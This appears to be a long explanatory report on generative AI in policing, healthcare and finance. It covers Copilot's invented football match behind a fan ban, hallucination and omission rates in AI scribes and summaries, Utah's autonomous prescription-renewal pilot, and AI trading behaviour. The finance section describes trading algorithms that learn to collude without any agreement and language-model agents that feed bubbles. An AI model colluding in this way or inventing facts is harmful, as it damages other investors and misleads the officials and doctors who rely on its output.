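In October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on safety at sports grounds, decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended this. In a report to the group, the police stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. That match never took place, and the claim came from a search that someone in the force had made with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

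Two official inquiries established most of the sequence of events. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews for *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*. The Home Affairs Committee, made up of members of the House of Commons, questioned the police twice for its report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

| Date | Event |
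|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | West Midlands officers ask Dutch police about disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024 |
| 7 October | Police brief the advisory group orally; Cooke finds the main briefing materially accurate |
| 10 October | A commander's letter to the group's chair contains false claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search |
| 16 October | The group decides on the ban |
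| 24 October | The group considers the matter afresh, using a written police report that includes the invented match |
| 6 November | The match takes place without Maccabi supporters |
| 1 December and 6 January 2026 | The chief constable tells MPs that AI was not the source |
| 12 January | He writes to MPs that it was |

The written report with the invented match therefore came eight days after the original decision. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) said the briefing of 24 October had "underpinned" the ban. By Cooke's dates, it could have underpinned only the reconsideration. However, Cooke infers that the commanders already had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban.

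The false claims about Amsterdam probably mattered more. Police called their assessment of the events there the "tipping point" for the ban, and the Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims came from a Copilot query. Published accounts do not fully separate these claims from errors made by people. For example, the 24 October report included the claim that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told the inspectors that one person had gone into a canal, and that he was a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

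The same report gave the number of Dutch officers on duty as 5,000, but the Dutch figure was 1,200. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the 5,000 a "professional assumption". Readers could not tell this human guess from Copilot's invention, because the report presented both as fact.

Several people could have stopped the errors. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure, but some of the material bypassed it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The most senior level of the force approved the report. The advisory group's chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", but the committee found that the group did not challenge what it received. An officer had thrown away his handwritten notes of the call with the Dutch police after writing them up in an email, so nobody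 could check the email against the notes.

Guildford first attributed the match to "social media scraping" and then to a Google search, and told MPs that the force did not use AI. The committee found that the use of Copilot appeared to be unauthorised and that staff had not initially told Guildford about it. It concluded that he had not intentionally misled MPs, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

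Cooke's main explanation is that confirmation bias led officers, who expected trouble from Maccabi supporters, to overstate the evidence for it. He found no sign that antisemitism had played a part. Copilot gave false material to people who were already inclined to believe it, and banning the tool would not have removed that inclination. *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings* reports that the force has suspended Copilot, but its publisher, Particle.news, is an aggregator and a weak source.

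The errors damaged trust in the force, especially among Birmingham's Jewish residents. Guildford retired in January. In August the IOPC said it was investigating him, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC has made no findings against any of them, and disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

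A correction could help the supporters only if it came before the match on 6 November. The Sunday Times published its doubts about the police evidence on 23 November, 17 days after the match, and MPs learned that AI was involved 67 days after it. The council could have let the supporters in at any time before kick-off, but the people who might have reversed the ban did not know they had a reason to.

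### Checking the work and still saving time

The usual remedy for these problems is to have a person check the output. Relins and Birks think this is incoherent for many of the tasks police want to give to general-purpose AI. An older tool, such as face-matching software, does one narrow job with a known error rate. The officer then weighs the result against other facts about the case rather than repeating the comparison.

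A language model that summarises intelligence does the analyst's job. To find an error in the summary, the analyst has to know the right analysis already or work it out from the documents. She didn't need the model if she already knows it, and working it out is the work the model was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that police forces can get the promised savings only to the extent that they relax the checking, and therefore favour pausing operational use until better evidence exists.

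Their argument can be put as a comparison of times. AI saves an officer time only if

generating + checking + repairing < doing the work by hand

Relins and Birks in effect claim that checking alone takes about as long as doing the work. That is plausible for a judgement based on a long file, but wrong for a single fact. Anyone in West Midlands Police could have looked up Maccabi's fixtures in a minute or two. Nobody did, so the problem there was that no one had the job of tracing each claim to a source.

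Drafting a report about an incident the officer attended is an intermediate case. She knows what happened but hasn't typed it up, so a draft can still be useful. Suppose she would need 25 minutes to write a report on a 30-minute incident. Checking a draft against her memory takes only five minutes, but she may miss the word "admitted". Playing the whole recording is thorough, but it takes 30 minutes, which is longer than writing the report herself.

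She could instead play only the passages behind statements that could decide the case, such as an admission, a threat or consent to a search. That might take three more minutes. Draft One can show the draft beside the transcript and video, which should make such checks easier. These checks would catch the false admission but not an important remark that the draft left out. Officers can also build one narrative from several colleagues' recordings, in which case the officer who signs it cannot check part of it against her own memory.

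The best evidence on time is *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial by Adams, Barter and colleagues of AI-assisted report writing with 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized American police department. Across 755 reports, the assistance made no significant difference to how long officers took. This fits Relins and Birks's argument if the officers spent the time they saved on checking, but the trial did not measure how carefully anyone read the reports. It also covered only one department, which used an early version of the product. EFF found that some agencies reported no real saving, while others were full of praise.

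Searching case files looks like the best counterexample to Relins and Birks, but it is only a partial one. A detective might ask a model to find every message on a seized phone that mentions a certain address. If it returns 12, each linked to the original, she can check them all in a few minutes, while reading every message on the phone would take days. But to be sure that the model missed none, she would still have to read the rest.

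An investigator can reduce the doubt about messages the model rejected by reading a random sample of them. If the model rejected 10,000 messages and she finds nothing relevant in a random 300, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected messages, or 100, are relevant. (The limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.) A detective looking for leads may accept this, but it is not good enough for a prosecutor who has to disclose any message that helps the defence, because a single missed message could clear the accused.

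Relins and Birks make a related objection to rules that require strict checking only for "high-stakes" uses, because the same search result or summary may begin as a convenience for one detective and later inform a decision to charge. A colleague who reuses it needs to know how thoroughly the first detective checked it, and for what purpose.

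## Medical records, advice and treatment

Medical notes, like a detective's search results, get reused. A doctor writes a note mainly to remember a consultation, but a surgeon who has never met the patient may rely on it years later. Generative AI now drafts such notes and has other uses that affect patients more directly. The table lists five uses, from least to most direct.

| Use | Who checks the output | How soon an error can do harm |
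|---|---|---|
| Notes from consultations | The doctor who was in the room | Usually at a later decision, days or years away |
| Record summaries | A doctor who may not know the patient | At the decision the summary is for, within minutes in an emergency |
| Draft replies to patients | The doctor or nurse who sends them | When the patient acts on the message, often the same day |
| Diagnostic advice | The treating doctor | When the doctor orders a test or treatment |
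| Autonomous prescription renewal | A doctor beforehand at first, later a doctor afterwards | At the first dose |

### How an error enters the record and spreads

An AI scribe records the consultation and transcribes it. A language model then turns the transcript into a note, which the doctor edits and signs. Errors can arise in both the transcription and the drafting of the note.

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that her mother once reacted badly to penicillin, and the AI scribe writes, "Reports previous reaction to penicillin." The doctor is thinking about the patient's cough and signs the note without noticing the mistake. A nurse uses the note to update the allergy list. At the next visit the scribe draws on that list, so the reaction appears in a second note, and a summary for a hospital admission shortens it to "penicillin allergy". Two years later the patient has a serious infection,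 and the hospital doctor chooses a second-best antibiotic because of the recorded allergy. If the doctor checks the record, she will find the allergy in four places, all of which come from the scribe's original mistake.

Omissions spread too. If a note leaves out that the patient stopped taking a blood thinner last week, the drug stays on the medication list and will appear in the next summary. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the doctor has to notice something that isn't there. She has the best chance of catching one before she signs the note, while she still remembers the conversation, because any later correction has to reach every copy.

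### Error rates in transcripts, notes and summaries

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes the best-known study of invented speech, from 2024. Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 audio clips through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these, 38%, or roughly 50 transcripts, were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority.

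*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that transcripts of recordings with long pauses contained more invented text. It also cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues, in which a newer version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of audio clips that contained no speech. Much of this text was filler, such as repeated acknowledgements, which a doctor would probably notice and delete. The 40.3% figure is not an error rate for consultations, although consultations do include silences, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

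Tests of transcription don't cover the language model that writes the note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Asgari and colleagues had doctors check 12,999 sentences in 450 notes that language models had written from consultation transcripts. The doctors classed 1.47% of the sentences as invented, and 44% of those as serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. That is about 84 serious inventions, or roughly one for every five notes. The notes also wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and about a sixth of those omissions were serious. These figures are averages across 18 experimental setups of varying quality, so they don't give the error rate of any one product.

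Doctors remove many such errors when they review the drafts. *For the record* cites a study in which review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those notes are a poor guide to the error rate of today's scribes, but they suggest that a reviewer who was present at the conversation can catch many errors. In simulations, however, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would add up to 90 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients.

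A doctor who checks a summary of someone else's notes has no memory of the events to compare it with. *What’s Going On With Me* studied letters that GPT-4 wrote for patients from their hospital discharge letters, and found that 31 of 860 sentences were medically wrong. GPT-4 had added 24% of the sentences from its own general knowledge. The error rate was higher for conditions where GPT-4 took a smaller share of sentences from the discharge letter. Letters on high blood pressure took 83% of their sentences from it, and 2.5% of sentences were wrong. For diabetic kidney disease, the figures were 63% and 4.5%. Letters on diabetes fell in between on both measures. Three conditions and an old model aren't enough to show that this pattern holds generally, but a hospital could reasonably require that every sentence in a summary link to a place in the record.

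### Draft replies to patients

Some record systems offer doctors an AI-drafted reply when a patient writes to them online. The patient may act on the reply without speaking to anyone, and some errors cause harm as soon as someone reads them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test of GPT-4 on messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17, which parents or other adults sometimes use on the child's behalf. GPT-4 recognised that an adult was writing in 76% of the messages that adults had sent. It disclosed confidential information unprompted in fewer than 1% of cases, but a clinic can't undo a disclosure once a parent has read it.

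*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty practising primary-care doctors answered patients' messages in a simulated inbox, with an AI draft for each reply. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed the error, and 7 to 9 sent the draft without changing a word.

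Those figures imply that, for each faulty draft, several doctors edited the text and still left the error in. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. But a doctor may shorten a draft or make it friendlier without checking its facts, so a hospital that uses the number of edits to measure checking will overestimate how many errors its staff catch.

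The simulation included only 20 doctors, so its measured miss rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 85%. The patients were also fictional, so the doctors didn't know them. A family doctor might notice at once that a draft mentions a drug her own patient stopped taking.

### Prescription renewal in Utah

Diagnostic advice still has to pass through a doctor, who can be misled by it, as the trials in Pakistan showed. Utah is testing what happens without that step. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement that lets software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, and waived its own rules against this. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. A renewal works like this:

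1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a network with data on patients' prescriptions. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
3. The software asks about the condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health.
4. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It refers complex or doubtful cases to a doctor.

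The software may not start or change a treatment. The patient and the pharmacist can each ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist sees that the prescription came from an AI system. The list of about 190 permitted drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances and injections.

Human review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the agreement counts patients.)

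The move to the second phase matters most for control, because doctors can no longer prevent a wrong renewal by reviewing it beforehand, and by the time they do review it the patient may have taken the drug. By the third phase, doctors will never review most mistakes. If the software made 1,000 renewals a month and 1% contained a serious mistake, a 10% sample would include, on average, one of the ten mistakes. The first phase is also too short to rule out a 1% rate. Even if doctors found no serious mistake in 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of thumb used earlier for the detective's sample (3 ÷ 250).

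### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

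Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor would hold back about 65 of them, and about 22 would satisfy neither doctor. Once the software works alone, all 720 go to the pharmacy.

The 97% figure is flattering because a second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the approval rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on the information the software had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney disease, the software and the doctor would both miss it and count as agreeing. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. According to the slides, the state has also begun an independent evaluation.

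After about three months, the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. But the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so all these results come from a period when a doctor could stop a bad renewal, and they provide little evidence of how the software would perform alone.

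Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the agreement only after the launch, asked for an immediate suspension in April 2026. The state declined, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Its reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), pointed out that a licensed doctor was reviewing every refill. That was a fair answer then, but it will no longer apply once the second phase begins.

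### Missing records and riskier drugs

The main clinical objection is that Doctronic's software is not required to see the patient's full medical record. Surescripts may still show a prescription as active after a hospital doctor has stopped it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that this kind of information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. It still decided not to require the full record, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and ask those who refuse why.

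The office argues that requiring records would add little safety because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The same memorandum weakens this argument by proposing that patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban have current laboratory values on file, and that those on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. It also recommends removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. The state has since dropped one drug, according to its slides, or two, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

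### Who is liable

Each renewal carries the name of a doctor, who may have had no contact with the patient. The agreement protects that doctor from discipline by the state licensing division for relying on the software. It does not take away an injured patient's right to sue.

In its terms of service, however, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A renewal costs $4, so for most patients the cap would have been $200. In its May memorandum, the state asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and not to apply the cap to renewals. Becker's reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard as a doctor. Stanford health-law professor Michelle Mello says in the law school's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet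 settled whether a company in this position has a doctor's responsibility.

Mello also warned of "scope creep", and Utah has been quick to add pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more that the state announced in October 2026. One, run by Nolla Health, lets software issue new prescriptions for acne, which Doctronic's software may not do. It covers only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. HealthDay reports that a doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, and that a physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews. Nolla met the board before the launch, so the state seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic.

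### When the model changes after approval

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had found so many referrals overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state says it is in no hurry. A tuned system would approve cases that the present one refers to a doctor, so the 91% agreement rate would not apply to it. Under the agreement, Doctronic is expected to feed clinical outcomes back into the software's training, but no new round of advance review is required after such a change.

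The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more formal way of handling drift. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes later without applying again. FDA guidance asks for three parts:

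- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for making them, with the data, the tests and the results a new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

For example, the plan for a device that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might allow yearly retraining on new hospital data. The manufacturer could release a new version under the plan only if it detected at least 90% of the cases in a fixed test set without raising more false alarms. A version that also predicted kidney failure would need a new application, because it would have a new purpose.

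Such plans suit a device with a measurable pass mark, which a model that summarises records usually lacks. A manufacturer that builds its product on another company's language model also has to know when that company changes the model, and be able to keep the old version running until the new one has passed its tests.

Many of the tools in this section never go through this process, because US law does not count them as medical devices. Companies generally treat AI scribes and draft replies as outside device law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative software and some decision support for health professionals. Decision support is excluded only if professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exclusion. The condition for decision support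 assumes that doctors can and will check the advice, but the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt this.

The exclusion for decision support doesn't obviously fit Doctronic's software, which deals directly with patients. According to Becker's, the FDA nevertheless told Politico the pilot was outside its purview. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled it won't intervene. For now, the pilot's patients depend on Utah's agreement for protection.

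### Benefits and human error rates

In some studies, AI saves doctors a small amount of time. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two AI scribes or to work as usual. One scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual practice, while the other made no significant difference. The review of portal messaging found inconsistent time savings from AI-drafted replies, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

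The strongest evidence that a language model can improve care in ordinary clinics comes from Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had a tool that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' own reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study. The clinicians made their own decisions first, and the software interrupted only when it detected a problem. This may explain why the results were better than in trials where doctors start from the model's answer.

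Notes written by clinicians also contain many errors. In a 2020 survey by Bell and colleagues of 22,889 American patients who had read their doctors' notes, 21% reported a mistake, and about four in ten of those considered it serious. These figures reflect patients' opinions and can't be compared directly with the sentence-level error counts for AI notes. Still, a hospital that rejects an AI scribe because one note in five contains a serious error should find out how many of its current notes do.

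The same applies to prescriptions. Utah's memorandum notes that doctors often approve refills from a queue with little review of recent tests, and that pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill based on dispensing history alone. It also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, but that figure includes people who cannot afford the drug, and faster renewal will not help them. The state does not yet have robust evidence that the pilot is beneficial. It may struggle to get any, because the agreement's benchmarks do not include a comparison group of patients who renew through an ordinary clinic.

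## Trading, credit and payments

Once Utah's pilot moves past its first phase, doctors will see prescription renewals only after they have gone to the pharmacy. Stock-trading firms also stopped reviewing individual orders in advance long ago, because their systems send orders faster than anyone can read them. On 1 August 2012, a system at the American broker Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

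### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, reconstructed the morning's events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. According to the order, the trouble began in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked properly without it.

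In July 2012 Knight installed new code so its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Technicians copied the code to the servers in stages, and one technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

When trading opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

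Knight had received a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up at the opening. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not show the limits that applied, and lagged when volume was high. They had no procedure for such an incident, so the technology team looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. The team also removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and about $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short.

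Under the time test, nobody could have prevented the first losses. Trades execute faster than a person can react, and they are binding once executed, except for the few that an exchange may cancel as clearly erroneous. But the loss could have been kept below its final total. Staff saw the positions at the opening and spent almost all of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and making it work. On average, the unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute, and each minute eventually cost Knight about $10 million. If someone had read and understood the first email, the firm would have had 89 minutes to act before the market opened.

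An automatic limit would have acted faster than any of these people. The account where the positions collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block orders. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

SMARS was conventional, rule-based software with no generative AI, and it did what its code specified. The case is still relevant to AI agents because most of the failures were outside the program. Nobody checked the installation or read the warnings, a limit had no effect, and an attempted repair spread the fault. Knight had already had a smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It tightened the controls on that system but did not ask whether other systems could also send bad orders.

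### What generative AI adds

Knight Capital's engineers could in principle have found their fault by reading the code. When a bank's language model makes a bad trade, there is no faulty line of code to find, so the bank must work out which combination of prompt, data and training led to the trade.

A model's explanation of its own advice may be wrong. Suppose a model advises a bank to refuse a loan and writes that the applicant has too much debt. The debt is real and the reason is sensible, so the credit officer accepts it. But the model may have responded to something else in the file, such as the applicant's address. The officer could test this by running two altered copies of the file, one with half the debt and one with a different address. If only the new address changes the advice, the stated reason was not the one that mattered. Tobias Adrian, an economist who spoke at a European Central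 Bank forum in June 2026, said that firms and supervisors both need to understand the basis of a loan decision. *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2026) calls the difficulty of doing so the "explainability gap".

Agents can also move money on instructions too vague for an ordinary payment program. At the same forum, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England gave the example of a customer who might soon ask an agent to "refill my fridge". The request includes no budget and no instructions for when the usual brand has run out. If the agent spends £300, the customer may say that she never agreed to it, but the bank will have a valid instruction from her agent. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) lists the questions that regulators and industry still have to settle, including how a customer consents to a series of payments and who is liable for a mistaken one.

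Another problem is that if many firms build on the same few models, the same news can lead them to take the same action at the same time.

### Ten firms and one signal

Suppose ten firms hold the same bond, and each sells $100 million of it when its model gives a sell signal, which happens on one day in ten. Buyers can absorb $400 million of sales a day, so the price falls sharply on any day when at least five firms sell. The table compares ten firms whose signals are independent with ten that all receive the same signal, assuming 250 trading days a year.

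| | Independent signals | Same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Average sales per day | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chance that at least five firms sell on a given day | 0.16% | 10% |
| How often the price falls sharply | About once in two and a half years | About 25 days a year |
| Chance that all ten sell on a given day | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

Each firm sells on one day in ten in both columns. A supervisor who inspected the firms one at a time could not tell the two columns apart, and neither could a firm that tested only its own model. Five firms sharing a signal are enough, because together they will sell $500 million on 10% of days, even if the other five are independent.

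The example is exaggerated, because firms that use the same model still give it different instructions, data and portfolios. It also leaves out that a fall in price may itself lead other models to sell, which would make matters worse. Selling together is sometimes correct, because if the bond's issuer really is about to default, ten quick sales bring the price down to its correct level.

Suppose ten banks each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, almost every creditworthy applicant can get a loan from at least one of them. But if the banks all use the same model and it makes the same mistakes at each bank, all ten will refuse the same 10%.

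### Experiments with language-model traders

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a US Federal Reserve working paper, tested whether language models follow a crowd. It used the models to repeat a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded an asset of uncertain value. Each participant could see earlier trades and received a private signal, a colour that hinted whether the asset's value was high or low. The paper calls a decision rational if it relies on the private signal. Four language models made rational decisions 61–97% of the time across different versions of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models set their signal aside because of other participants' trades in 0–9% of decisions, compared with around 20% for the professionals. When the models did so, they traded against the trend.

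The models' independence was partly a fault, even though it sounds reassuring for financial stability. Earlier trades can contain other people's information, and the models made too little use of it. When Hansen and Lee instructed the models to maximise profit and explained how, the models followed the crowd when that was profitable, though still not readily. A bank that adopted such a model would probably give it similar instructions.

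When green marked a probable high value and red a probable low one, the models did about as well as with neutral colours. When the researchers swapped green and red, the models made very few rational decisions, even though the colours contained no financial information beyond their assigned meanings. A trader who explained those decisions only in terms of values and probabilities would have missed that the swapped colours were the cause.

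The experiment also doesn't test the danger in the ten-firm example. Those firms sell together without watching one another, because they use the same model and it processes the same news. This can happen even if the model has no tendency to follow other traders. Hansen and Lee leave this question aside, and they averaged four models' responses to create each AI trader, so their results don't show how any one model behaved.

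Bubbles need a different set-up. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six language-model agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 rounds. The asset paid an average dividend of 3 per round and the interest rate was 5%, so it was worth 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. The forecasts themselves determined the price:

price = (average forecast for the next round + 3) ÷ 1.05

If all six agents forecast a price of 60, the price is 60. If they all always forecast 100, the price is about 98, so their forecast is nearly right. Because the agents earned points for accuracy, they would collect about 93% of the maximum while overvaluing the asset by two-thirds. The market's design gives agents an incentive to agree with each other's mistakes, as real markets often do.

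The 15 models that Saxena and colleagues tested behaved very differently. Some advanced models settled on a price of 60 when they traded with copies of themselves, while others produced bubbles like those of human players. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. When different models traded together, the same line-up could produce a calm market in one run and repeated bubbles in the next. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents were models that produced them when trading with copies of themselves. Advanced models that had been steady when trading with their copies began to follow the trend when they traded with trend-followers, which could raise their profits but also make prices more volatile.

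Earlier results were more reassuring. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the LLM traders kept prices closer to the asset's underlying value than people do and did not reproduce the large bubbles seen in human markets. Saxena and colleagues suspect that such results reflect the limited variety of agents in the experiments. If they are right, a firm that tests its trading agent only against copies of that agent will learn little about how it behaves among other firms' agents.

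Instructions can substantially change how AI agents trade. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 language models over 20 rounds of trading a share with a constant value of 14. Mispricing ranged from almost none with DeepSeek V3 to severe bubbles with Llama 3.1 70B. During bubbles, the agents often wrote that the share was overpriced and that they planned to sell it to someone else later. Prompts that told every agent to focus on underlying value made the bubbles smaller, and prompts that encouraged following the trend made them larger.

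Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require such calming instructions in commercial trading agents. But they gave the instructions to everyone in the market at once. A single firm that dropped them might profit from the bubble while its rivals held back, and a regulator would have to inspect private prompts to detect this. The result also implies that a popular prompt with the wrong emphasis could make many firms' agents more excitable at the same time.

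Ouyang and Sui also found that an agent that wrote about buying was significantly more likely to place a buy order, and they conclude that the written reasoning drives the trade. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the same model produced both the text and the order after seeing the same prices, so the prices could have caused both. To show that the reasoning matters, they would need to alter the text and see whether the order changed.

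None of these markets involved real money, and most of the models are no longer current. Ouyang and Sui also note that their markets contained no people and that many commercial trading systems are not language models that follow a prompt. Central banks want their own evidence, and in June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements announced *Project Logos*, in which it is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to observe language-model portfolio managers in a simulated market.

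### Algorithms that learn to collude

Firms collude when they limit competition with one another so that they all earn more. The legal test is usually whether they made an agreement. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that trading algorithms can reach the same outcome without any agreement, communication or instruction to collude.

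These algorithms were reinforcement learning programs, not language models. Such a program tries different actions and comes to repeat those that have earned the most. In the simulation, several traders had private information about an asset. A trader who buys aggressively on such information moves the price and so reveals some of the information, which reduces everyone's profit. The algorithms learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have in a competitive market.

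The algorithms came to collude in one of two ways, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, an algorithm could infer from the price that somebody had traded aggressively. The algorithms then learned a price-trigger strategy, in which each trades cautiously while the price behaves as expected and aggressively if it doesn't. The threat of retaliation kept them all cautious. When there was a lot of random trading, the price revealed too little for this strategy to work, but collusion could still arise from bad learning. An algorithm would try an aggressive trade, lose money through bad luck, and wrongly abandon the strategy for good. If all the algorithms made this mistake, they all ended up cautious. In slides, Goldstein (2026) calls the first way "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

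Either way, other investors find it harder to trade, and prices contain less information. Goldstein's slides also describe later simulations in which more advanced algorithms learned to create bubbles by buying together, then caused a crash-like fall in prices by selling together.

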